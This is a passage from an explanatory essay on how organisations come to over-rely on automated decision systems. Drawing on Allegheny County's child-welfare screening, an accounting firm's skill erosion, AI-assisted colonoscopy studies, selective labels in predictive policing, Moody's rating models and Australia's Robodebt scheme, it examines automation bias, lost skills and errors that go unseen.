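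Either account could be true even if officers had no automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make this point about military AI in general, arguing that if standing procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior people who wrote the procedures are at fault. Records of how long each check took, what else the officer consulted and how many names officers rejected would do much to settle the dispute over Lavender.

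### Staff who overrode wrong scores

People don't always defer to an algorithm. They may abandon it after seeing it make a mistake, even though it is still more accurate than they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this *algorithm aversion* in 2015. It can be as harmful as deference. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

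The best field evidence that staff can tell which outputs to reject comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contact with public services. The tool displayed a "mandatory" label on the cases with the highest predicted risk that a child would be removed from home, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject these cases.

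The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed some wrong data into the scores, often a zero in place of the correct value. This allowed a test that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with what the screeners saw and did.

Screeners paid attention to the tool. Among cases that warranted the mandatory label, they sent 58% for investigation before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. But they did not follow it blindly. They sent 66% of all the cases that carried the label, and only 57% of those labelled by mistake.

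They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent social workers to almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but to only about 30% of the others. The social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% in the second, so the screeners had picked up a real difference.

The screeners still sent more than half of the wrongly labelled cases for investigation, though some of these may have deserved it on other grounds. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the tool's own corrected score, which may also be wrong about the child.

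Overrides can also introduce errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term *selective adherence* for officials following algorithmic advice when it matches their stereotypes. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no racial difference in overrides large enough to widen existing gaps.

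### Why the screeners could disagree

The type of task does not explain the difference between the screeners in Pennsylvania and the Spanish police. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasting. But both the Allegheny tool and VioGén forecast violence or neglect in the home.

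The effort of overriding a system does not fully explain why staff follow its output. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject mandatory labels, but they still rejected a third of them. Such requirements seem to do less harm when staff have good evidence to support an override.

The evidence available to staff is a more likely explanation. Allegheny's screeners heard the original call and had the access and time to check the county's records, which still held the correct data when the score did not. A Spanish officer has the advantage of meeting the victim, but the rating comes largely from answers that the same officer typed in. If the woman is too frightened to mention a weapon, both the officer and the software may miss it. The aircraft experiments support this explanation, since participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, where they had less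 information.

Experience of working unaided may matter just as much. The Allegheny data end in December 2017, 17 months after the tool arrived, and the screeners had learned to make these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues say they do not know whether screeners who started after the tool arrived would catch its mistakes equally well. VioGén has been in use since 2007, so many Spanish officers have presumably never rated a victim without it.

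## How the ability to decide without the system is lost

Some Spanish officers learned to rate a victim's risk before VioGén arrived, but may since have forgotten how through lack of practice. This is *skill erosion*, the gradual loss of the ability to do a task that a system now does. Newer officers may never have learned how. An organisation can also lose the ability to decide without the system by cutting posts, as the screening office did.

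Each of these losses needs a different remedy. A refresher course may restore a forgotten skill, but it won't replace sixteen missing analysts, and recruits who never learned the method have to learn it from the beginning. A Finnish accounting firm had all three problems when it stopped using a piece of software.

### An accounting firm gives up its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm of nearly 1,000 employees, which it calls AccComp to protect the firm's identity. One of AccComp's units does the accounts of other companies. This includes accounting for *fixed assets*, such as buildings, machines and cars, which lose value over time. Accountants must record the loss once for the client's accounts and again for its taxes, under rules that often give different figures. They must also track the difference, because a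 mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

In 2008 AccComp bought a program that did nearly all of this. An accountant entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. If the tax office asked about an unusual item, the report usually contained the answer.

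In 2015 AccComp's management replaced the program, along with the firm's main accounting system, with a single platform for everything. The new platform had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. (The firm had used the program for seven years by this account. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, an earlier report on the same firm, say it was more than a decade.)

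The accountants had a chance to request features for the new platform, but they couldn't list everything the old program did. One of them said people had talked of leaving out some "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between the two sets of figures. For a year or more nobody did this by hand, because the accountants didn't know it needed doing. They found out when clients and the tax agency asked why the balance sheets didn't match. AccComp had to hire the old program's supplier to reconstruct the figures, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's numbers again.

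Managers could have left out the same function even with highly skilled staff, but skilled accountants would probably have noticed the gap the first time they prepared a tax report.

### How reliance wore the skill away

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with causal loops, in which an effect feeds back into its own cause. A *balancing loop* counteracts a change, and a *reinforcing loop* amplifies it.

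The accountants had a burdensome task, and two balancing loops could relieve it. They could work through the task attentively and get better at it, which would make it easier after a long delay. Or they could hand it to the software, which made it easier at once. The second option also set off a reinforcing loop:

1. The software does the task well, so the accountants rely on it more.
2. Reliance makes them complacent.
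3. Complacent accountants give the task less attention.
4. Their skill declines, so the task would now be harder without the software.
5. They therefore rely on the software even more.

The accountants became less attentive in three ways. They lost track of what happened between their input and the finished report, and rarely looked at the program's reasoning even though it could display it. They also stopped maintaining their competence. One recalled tuning out during training on new tax rules because the program would apply them anyway. Finally, they stopped checking the reports they sent to the tax agency, although they were legally responsible for them. One accountant answered the agency's questions by pasting in the program's own text.

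Managers' decisions created another reinforcing loop. Because the software made the unit more productive, managers saw no reason to insist on training. They had made one accountant responsible for staying expert and teaching the rest, but they only encouraged the others to attend outside courses and never tested their knowledge. The designated expert disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards, when the firm most needed someone who understood the work.

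### Why nobody noticed

Nobody at AccComp noticed the skill disappearing because nobody had to use it. A person who has forgotten how to do a task makes no mistakes while a program does it for them. The signs managers could see even improved, as questions from the tax office, once routine, almost stopped after the program arrived. This reflected the combined work of the accountants and the software, but managers could easily take it as evidence that the team was competent.

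The accountants also felt that the knowledge was still available. The supplier updated the program whenever the law changed, and anyone who wanted the program's explanations could read them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that these explanations made people more willing to rely on the program, although its makers had intended them partly to keep users informed. The head of the unit, who could do the work herself, was surprised to find how little her staff knew. When she asked one accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

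### How the firm recovered

The accountants opened old client records in the retired program and worked out its calculations by copying its forms into a spreadsheet. They studied tax law and the program's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. AccComp held workshops on example cases, required its staff to take outside courses and had them write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried again to automate the more repetitive steps, but this time it expected the whole team to understand the work.

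AccComp was fairly lucky. It could still open the old program, the supplier was willing to help for a fee, and some managers knew the manual method. Accountants could also correct its mistakes later, which isn't possible with a missed attack.

The evidence for this account comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the skill erosion themselves. Their stories agree, but the researchers relied on memories and had no measurements of anyone's skill from before the program arrived. The case is good evidence that a firm can lose a skill without noticing, but it can't show how often this happens. Also, according to the 2018 report by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, one of the two accountants they interviewed about the change had never done this work before the program arrived, so she had no manual skill to lose.

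Staffing also mattered. While the program was running, the unit could take on other work without adding people. Once the program was gone, the other accountant, who had previously handled fixed assets as a side task, spent most of her time on them.

### Doctors who worked with and without AI

Medicine has better measurements. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The clinics used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how doctors who were used to AI performed without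 it.

The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex and for which doctor did the examination.

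With the software, doctors at the same clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was 2.9 points higher than the unaided rate in the same months and 3.1 points lower than the unaided rate before the clinics adopted the software, though the 3.1-point gap could be due to chance. If the drop in unaided detection is real, comparing aided and unaided work in the same months overstates the software's benefit, because using the software has made unaided work worse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could have inflated the benefits reported in earlier trials.

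But AI may not have caused the drop. The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused it. At the start of 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, doing 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period compared with 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, which would help explain why detection was low even with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings.

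Lack of practice is also an unlikely explanation, since the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used AI during colonoscopies. A habit like this could form within three months, and might disappear just as quickly.

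Later studies have not found the same drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian percentages in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

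| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after starting to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after the trial's AI phase as before it, although the margin of error allows for a fall of roughly five points. The inexperienced doctors showed no improvement once the analysis took account of who did the examinations. Their combined rate rose because the three with the lowest starting rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

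The Norwegian measure could miss a decline in spotting very small growths, where AI may help most. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which the gains from AI were mostly in adenomas under 10 mm. The Polish results are consistent with such a decline, since the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, discusses another reassuring study, by Okumura and colleagues. They followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their performance in colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The editorial warns of possible bias because the research team included developers of the software.

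The Polish result is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not proof that AI erodes doctors' skill. In a December 2025 reply to letters about the study, three of its authors called their work "hypothesis-generating".

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why an organisation can't simply keep a person in reserve for emergencies. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators had once controlled the machinery by hand. Designers thought people were unreliable, so they automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. The operators' remaining job was to watch the system and take over if it failed.

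People are bad at watching for rare events, and their attention fades within about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Taking over from an automatic system is even harder. Operators keep their skills by using them, and the system leaves them few chances to do so. When the system fails, something unusual is probably going on, so the operator needs more skill than in ordinary manual work but has had less practice. The operator may also lack a clear idea of what the plant has been doing, because that takes time to build up.

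Better automation can make this loss of skill worse. Suppose an analyst who used to decide 1,000 cases a year now decides only those the system can't handle. If the system refers one case in 20, the analyst gets 50 a year. If the supplier improves the system and it refers only one in 200, the analyst gets 5, which are likely to be the hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on staff training.

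In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research on the disaster to argue that long reliance on cockpit automation can weaken pilots' awareness of their situation and their ability to respond to a crisis.

Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automatic system have usually done the work by hand. They supervise the system using skills they learned from that work, and their successors won't have those skills.

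### Recruits who never learned

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly the successors take over. Suppose that everyone knows the manual method when a system arrives, that the organisation replaces everyone who leaves, and that it never teaches newcomers the method. If a share t of the staff leaves each year, the share who know the method after n years is

(1 − t)ⁿ

If 15% of the staff leave each year, about 44% still know the method after five years (0.85⁵) and about 20% after ten (0.85¹⁰).

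| Staff who leave each year | Know the method after 5 years | Know the method after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 15% | 44% | 20% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% |

The calculation assumes that veterans and newcomers are equally likely to leave. In many workplaces newcomers leave sooner, so the knowledge would last longer. It would disappear faster if most veterans were close to retirement. The percentages also include people who learned the method but have since forgotten it, so the share who could still use it will be lower.

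If the invented screening office had kept all twenty analyst posts when the system arrived but never taught newcomers to read raw reports, about nine analysts could still read them after five years, and about four after ten. Four is also the number left when the office cut sixteen posts on the first day. An office can therefore lose most of its ability to decide without the system even if it cuts no posts, and its managers would see nothing unusual in the budget or the staff list.

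The smaller office is even more likely to lose the manual method. With the same turnover, there is about a 10% chance that none of its four analysts knows the method after five years, and a 42% chance after ten, which would leave nobody in the office to teach it.

The colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about this kind of loss. The "inexperienced" doctors in the Norwegian trial had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so the trial did not test what happens to people who learn with AI from the start.

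### When a skill can be let go

Keeping a skill takes time and money, and people constantly give up old skills without harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention handwriting after the spread of typing, and manual gear changes after the arrival of automatic gearboxes. AccComp's accounting manager valued what his team had relearned, but he also told the researchers that automation was the right choice because profit margins in his business were so thin.

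The doctors' case is less clear. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that AI may let doctors spend less effort on spotting growths and more on examining the whole bowel or deciding what to do next. They call this *skill reallocation*. They think it becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the system is missing, degraded or misleading.

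An organisation can safely lose a skill if nobody will need it again, either to do the work or to judge the result. A driver whose automatic car breaks down can borrow another automatic instead of driving a manual, and someone who doubts a calculator can try a second one instead of doing the sum by hand. Similarly, an organisation can manage without the skill if it could get an equivalent system before the delay caused serious harm and has some other way to catch the system's mistakes.

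AccComp met neither condition. Its new platform could not do the work, and its accountants were still responsible for reports they could no longer check. The screening office doesn't meet them either, since most reports go unread when the system is off, and nobody checks unflagged reports when it is on.

An organisation may not need to preserve the whole skill. AccComp's most damaging gap was that its accountants didn't know a step existed. An accountant who knew which steps the work required, and roughly what a sensible result looked like, could have left the sums to the software. That knowledge is easier to maintain than full manual skill, but it would not be enough for an office that has to handle the same number of cases by hand when its system stops.

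## Why the system's errors stop being seen

AccComp's accountants stopped noticing errors because they no longer knew what a correct report should contain. Many systems also decide which cases people see, and even an expert can't spot an error in a case they never see. Those errors go unrecorded, so the records make the system look better than it is. If the system also learns from those records, it may repeat its mistakes.

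### Misses that leave no record

Analysts at the invented screening office check every flag, so they discover all 41 of the day's false alarms. But the one genuine report that the system missed is among the 950 that nobody reads. The office will learn of it only if an attack follows or someone reports the same threat again.

This problem, called *selective labels*, arises when an organisation records outcomes only for the cases that an earlier decision picked out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, which was also the main example when Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the idea in 2017. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back for trial. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as a child's move into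 foster care, only in the cases they choose to investigate.

Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, *verification bias*, since at least 1983. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, it arises when only some patients get the test that settles whether they have a disease. Doctors tend to order that test for patients they suspect are ill, so the results can misrepresent how well a diagnostic method works on everyone else.

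*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the recorded outcome as

Y = Z × Y*

In the screening office, Y* is 1 if a report is genuine and 0 if it is harmless, and Z is 1 if somebody checked the report and 0 if nobody did. For the missed report, Y* is 1 but Z is 0, so the recorded outcome Y is 0. Harmless reports are also recorded as 0, so the office cannot tell the two apart from its files.

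The next table shows what would happen to the office's figures if the system missed more threats. In every row, the system still flags 9 genuine reports and 41 harmless ones.

| Genuine reports missed each day | Share of flags that are right | Share of genuine reports caught, from the records | True share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 100% | 90% |
| 5 | 18% | 100% | 64% |
| 20 | 18% | 100% | 31% |

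The office can honestly publish the 18%, but not any figure that depends on the misses, such as the share of threats the system catches. Overall accuracy would reveal little, even if the office could calculate it correctly. In the bottom row, the system classifies about 94% of reports correctly while missing more than two-thirds of the threats.

Old records are some help. Analysts found ten threats a day before the system arrived, so a fall to nine might make a manager suspicious. But there may be fewer threats now, and the old number becomes less useful as the years pass.

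### What a random sample would find

If another analyst read a random 50 of the 950 unflagged reports each day, the chance that the sample included the one report the system missed that day would be 1 in 19. The office would therefore find a missed report about once every 19 days.

One month without a miss would be little reassurance, because there is a 20% chance that the analyst finds nothing in the first 30 days. Over a year the analyst would find about 19 misses. Multiplying that by 19 gives an estimate of 361 for the year, or about one a day. Allowing for chance, a manager could then say that the system misses between 0.6 and 1.5 threats a day and catches between 85% and 94% of all threats.

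Sampling reveals a really bad system much sooner. If it missed 20 threats a day, the analyst would find about one every day.

Correcting the office's figures statistically would save the analyst's salary, but it requires assumptions about which cases get checked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* relies on two to get a single answer from selective records. Among cases that look alike in the data, whether somebody checked a case must be unrelated to its true outcome. Every kind of case must also have some chance of being checked, a condition called *overlap*. The office breaks the second condition if its system never flags reports below a fixed score. Without any assumptions, the 950 unread reports could contain anywhere from 0 to 950 threats, so the true share of threats caught could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

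*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) also argues that standard corrections often fail, even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. It proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes from cases on which experts consistently agree. This method could work in an office with good records of expert decisions, though it would also copy any mistake the experts shared. It would be less useful where no expert has read an unflagged report for years. A challenger model, a second model run on the same cases, might help identify which unflagged reports deserve attention, but somebody would still have to read them.

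### When the system learns from its own records

The problem can get worse if the office retrains its system on its own files, because those files depend on what the system flagged for analysts to read. Say the system tends to miss handwritten letters. Nobody reads the letters it misses, so the files show them as harmless, and the retrained system learns to flag even fewer.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics of this loop for police patrols. They used an urn, a standard device in probability theory. In the simplest version, a police force has one patrol and two neighbourhoods, A and B:

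1. The urn holds one ball for each crime on record, in a different colour for each neighbourhood.
2. Every day the force draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the patrol to that neighbourhood.
3. If the patrol discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

In the model, each neighbourhood has a fixed crime rate, unaffected by patrols, and the chance of discovering a crime on a visit equals that rate. The forecast uses only past crime records.

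If the two neighbourhoods have the same rate, the starting records and early luck determine where the patrol goes. Suppose the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B because the police used to visit A more often. On average, A then gets 60% of the visits and produces 60% of the new records. These records appear to confirm the original split, and collecting more of them will not correct it.

If the rates differ, the long-run outcome is more extreme. Suppose the patrol discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B's share of visits gradually approaches 100%, because each extra visit produces records that lead to more visits. Dividing visits in proportion to crime would give B about 52%.

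The speed of this shift depends heavily on the difference between the crime rates. If each neighbourhood starts with 100 records and the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the urn would take more than a trillion recorded crimes on average to reach a 90:10 split. If B's rate were 20%, it would take about 9,000. When crime rates are similar, the more realistic worry is therefore that an old imbalance will persist, not that one neighbourhood will eventually get all the patrols. But a force that always patrols the neighbourhood with the most records would reach that extreme immediately. Starting with 60 records for A and 40 for B, it would send every patrol to A and never find out that B has more crime.

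Residents also report crimes, and their reports can come from places the patrol doesn't visit. Ensign and colleagues found that adding these reports weakens the loop but does not remove it. They therefore propose filtering the crimes that patrols discover, so that the more likely the patrol was to visit a neighbourhood, the less likely the force is to add what it found there. With two neighbourhoods, A and B, the force can keep a discovery in A with a probability equal to B's current share of the urn, and a discovery in B with a probability equal to A's share.

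| For every 1,000 visits | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes discovered, at 10% and 11% | 60 | 44 |
| Share of discoveries kept | 40% | 60% |
| Records added to the urn | 24 | about 26 |

Before filtering, neighbourhood A looks more dangerous. Afterwards, the new records match the true ratio of 10 to 11, and the urn moves towards that ratio over time. The police force can add the filter without changing the forecasting software, since it changes only the input data. But the filter works only if patrols still visit both neighbourhoods sometimes, which is the overlap condition again. It also can't correct for officers who record an offence in one neighbourhood and overlook the same kind of offence in the other.

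Ensign and colleagues' proof and simulations show how a loop could arise, but not how far any real police force has drifted. Field evidence would require a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where officers go, such as a survey of victims, and preferably some patrols sent to places at random. Lum and Isaac, quoted in an American Mathematical Society essay, wrote that predictive policing "is predicting future policing, not future crime". Their remark applies best to offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and less well to burglary, because victims usually report it wherever the patrols are.

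### How Moody's kept updating the wrong model

An organisation can also preserve an error by rebuilding its model on fresh data without changing the assumption behind the error. The credit-rating agency Moody's did this before the 2008 financial crisis. Investors relied on its ratings of *mortgage-backed securities*, which pay out from pools of thousands of home loans. Banks divided each pool into slices, or *tranches*. The safest tranche received payments first, took losses last and could earn the top rating, AAA.

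*Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia* (Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser, 2023) reconstructs the rating process at Moody's from testimony, interviews and emails that government investigations gathered. An analyst put the issuer's data on each loan into a model, which estimated the pool's losses and how much protection a tranche needed for a AAA rating. A committee then discussed the result and voted on the rating.

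Moody's kept improving this model. The 1996 version used loan histories from 1987 to 1992. In 2003 the company introduced M3, which drew on more than 500,000 loans and simulated 1,250 possible paths for the economy. In 2006 it added M3 Subprime for loans to riskier borrowers, using the histories of about 2 million such loans.

Over the same years, the mortgage market changed more than the models did. The subprime market grew from $160 billion in 2000 to $520 billion in 2004. Before 2000, fewer than 2% of mortgages lacked extensive paperwork, but just before the crisis 27% required little or none.

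Omidvar and colleagues call the result *dynamic inertia*, in which an organisation keeps making changes but still fails to adapt. One of the four mechanisms they identify is *bounded retheorization*, in which an organisation makes only small changes to a model when the world has changed a lot. For example, Moody's continued to estimate defaults from house prices state by state, and gave little weight to a large nationwide fall because its historical data contained none.

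*Sedimentation of assumptions* means continuing to trust the same inputs after their quality has changed. Moody's relied on borrowers' credit scores even as people learned to game them. It also assumed lenders' data were accurate while the lenders were relaxing their standards. One manager recalled that, before 2007, people at Moody's had thought they did not need data from independent checks on the loans.

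The third mechanism, *simulation of the unknown future*, is the use of simulated scenarios to account for change. Moody's generated its 1,250 economic paths from historical relationships, with each simulated quarter building on the one before, although the paths looked like a wide range of futures. It later reused the simulation engine for M3 Subprime. When national house prices fell by 38%, a Moody's official conceded that the drop was more severe than the company had predicted from its statistics. Running 10,000 paths based on the same history would not have helped much.

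Finally, in *specialized compartmentalization*, each group looks after its own part and nobody is responsible for the whole. Mathematicians built the simulation engine, analysts chose settings for the loans, and committees adjusted the results. In a 2007 email, one of the model's developers worried that these ad hoc rules were producing "models that ape analysts' expectations".

Rising house prices probably helped to hide the trouble. A borrower who refinances pays off the old loan, so when refinancing was easy, even very risky borrowers could leave a loan pool before they caused a loss. Moody's analysts understood this, but they dealt with it by changing one setting in the subprime model. They lowered the assumed rate of refinancing, which raised the predicted losses.

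In July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities that banks had issued the year before. Omidvar and colleagues report that by mid-2008 it had downgraded 83% of its AAA-rated mortgage-backed tranches.

The models were not the only source of error. Moody's committees sometimes gave a deal a better rating than M3 Subprime indicated, as they did with a Citigroup deal in 2007, and a more accurate model would not have prevented this. Until the end of 2006, the committees also rated deals mainly by comparing them with earlier ones. This comparison was unlikely to expose the model's mistake, because both methods relied on the assumption that new loans would behave like old ones.

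Omidvar and colleagues chose Moody's because it was an extreme case, so their study can't show how often dynamic inertia occurs. Their witnesses were looking back at a disaster, often under oath, and had reason to blame a flawed model rather than a decision to protect profits. Still, the company's models and emails from before the crash support the main finding that Moody's repeatedly updated its models without revising some of their most important assumptions.

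### How Robodebt turned missing evidence into debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple automated calculation to claim back welfare payments. Lawyers, journalists, charities and tribunals all questioned the calculation, but the government kept using it for years.

The Department of Human Services paid benefits according to what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office usually had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt compared the two sets of records, and the department asked the person to explain any mismatch. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't provide other evidence the department accepted, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income.

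Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she receives benefits. She reports this correctly. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the system assumes she earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. If the rules took away 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above A$100, it would decide that she had received A$450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. She would get a bill for A$5,850, although she owes nothing. (This benefit rule is a simplified one.)

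Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students are especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Human Services had compared its files with tax records for years, but only to find cases to investigate. Each year its officers examined the roughly 20,000 cases that most strongly suggested an overpayment. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer provide exact pay dates. Under Robodebt, the department dropped that investigation and left the person to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. After September 2016 it sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases its officers had once reviewed in a year.

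These details come from the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, whose overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact. Many had moved house or no longer checked their welfare account. By 27 January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of everyone it had processed.

Robodebt recorded an unanswered letter as a debt, much as the screening office files an unread report as harmless. If the scheme's managers judged it by the debts it raised, a debt recorded because the letter went to the wrong address would look like a success.

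### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | News reports described plainly wrong debts, and a national welfare body explained the error to the minister | The government defended the scheme |
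| From 2017 | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Human Services reworked the individual cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in a draft opinion that the law did not allow it | Officials never had the opinion finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt | In November the government stopped raising debts solely from averages |

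The tribunal rulings could have ended the scheme much sooner. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled against such debts in 2017, and others reached similar decisions. Human Services disagreed but did not appeal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the tribunal did not publish rulings at this first level, so an appeal would have made the reasoning public. The department corrected only the cases of people who complained, and each correction removed evidence of a general fault.

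In 2019 a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in court, and government lawyers told Human Services that averaging had no legal basis in her case. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on the method, but it also asked for the Solicitor-General's opinion.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 and resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside watchdog, concluded in April that it met legal requirements. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the system worked. But the Ombudsman had depended on the departments for information, and the Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled his investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell of Human Services had misled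 Social Services officers while they were preparing the original proposal. The Commission called both officials' conduct corrupt but said there was not enough admissible evidence to prosecute them. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

Staff who dealt with the public had little power to correct the system. Human Services told compliance officers to send people back to the website, and the officers found the software as difficult as the public did. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the agency consult front-line staff when it designs programmes, and that managers have a process for responding to staff feedback.

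Automation was only part of the problem. Averaging is simple arithmetic, and officers had sometimes used it before, often with the person's agreement. Dishonest officials could also have defended a bad manual rule. But 20,000 letters a week left no time to investigate each case, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's finding that the system was "extremely rigid" once officials had coded its rules. An officer who saw that a student had worked for only half the year could have asked about it, but the software kept applying the rule until somebody changed it.

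Robodebt ran in various forms for more than four years, nearly three of them after its faults had become national news. The government had expected the package of measures that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. These sums include any correct debts based on averaged income, since the government cancelled those as well. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but nobody knows how many, because the department often raised a debt without getting the payslips needed to check it.

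## Why the system stays after its designers have left

Robodebt lasted largely because officials defended it. A system can also stay in use when nobody who built it is left to defend it, or even to explain how it works. The organisation may no longer understand it well enough to change it, or other offices may have started using its output. Abandoning the system may cost too much. Laws and official rules may also require people to treat the output as correct.

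### What the programmers take with them

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the main product of programming was not the code. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argues that it is the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world. He calls this understanding a *theory*, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur lists three things that programmers with a theory of their program can do, and that documents can't fully convey:

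- explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world
- explain why each part is the way it is
- see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and so change the program without spoiling its design.

Suppose the code in the invented screening office takes 20 points off any report under 40 words. A programmer added this rule because a telephone line kept sending in blank forms. Ten years later, the line has closed and the programmer has left. A new programmer can see what the rule does but can't tell whether it is safe to delete.

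A note in the manual would solve that particular problem. But Naur claims that no set of notes could cover everything, because people recognise similarities between situations much as they recognise faces, without being able to state the criteria.

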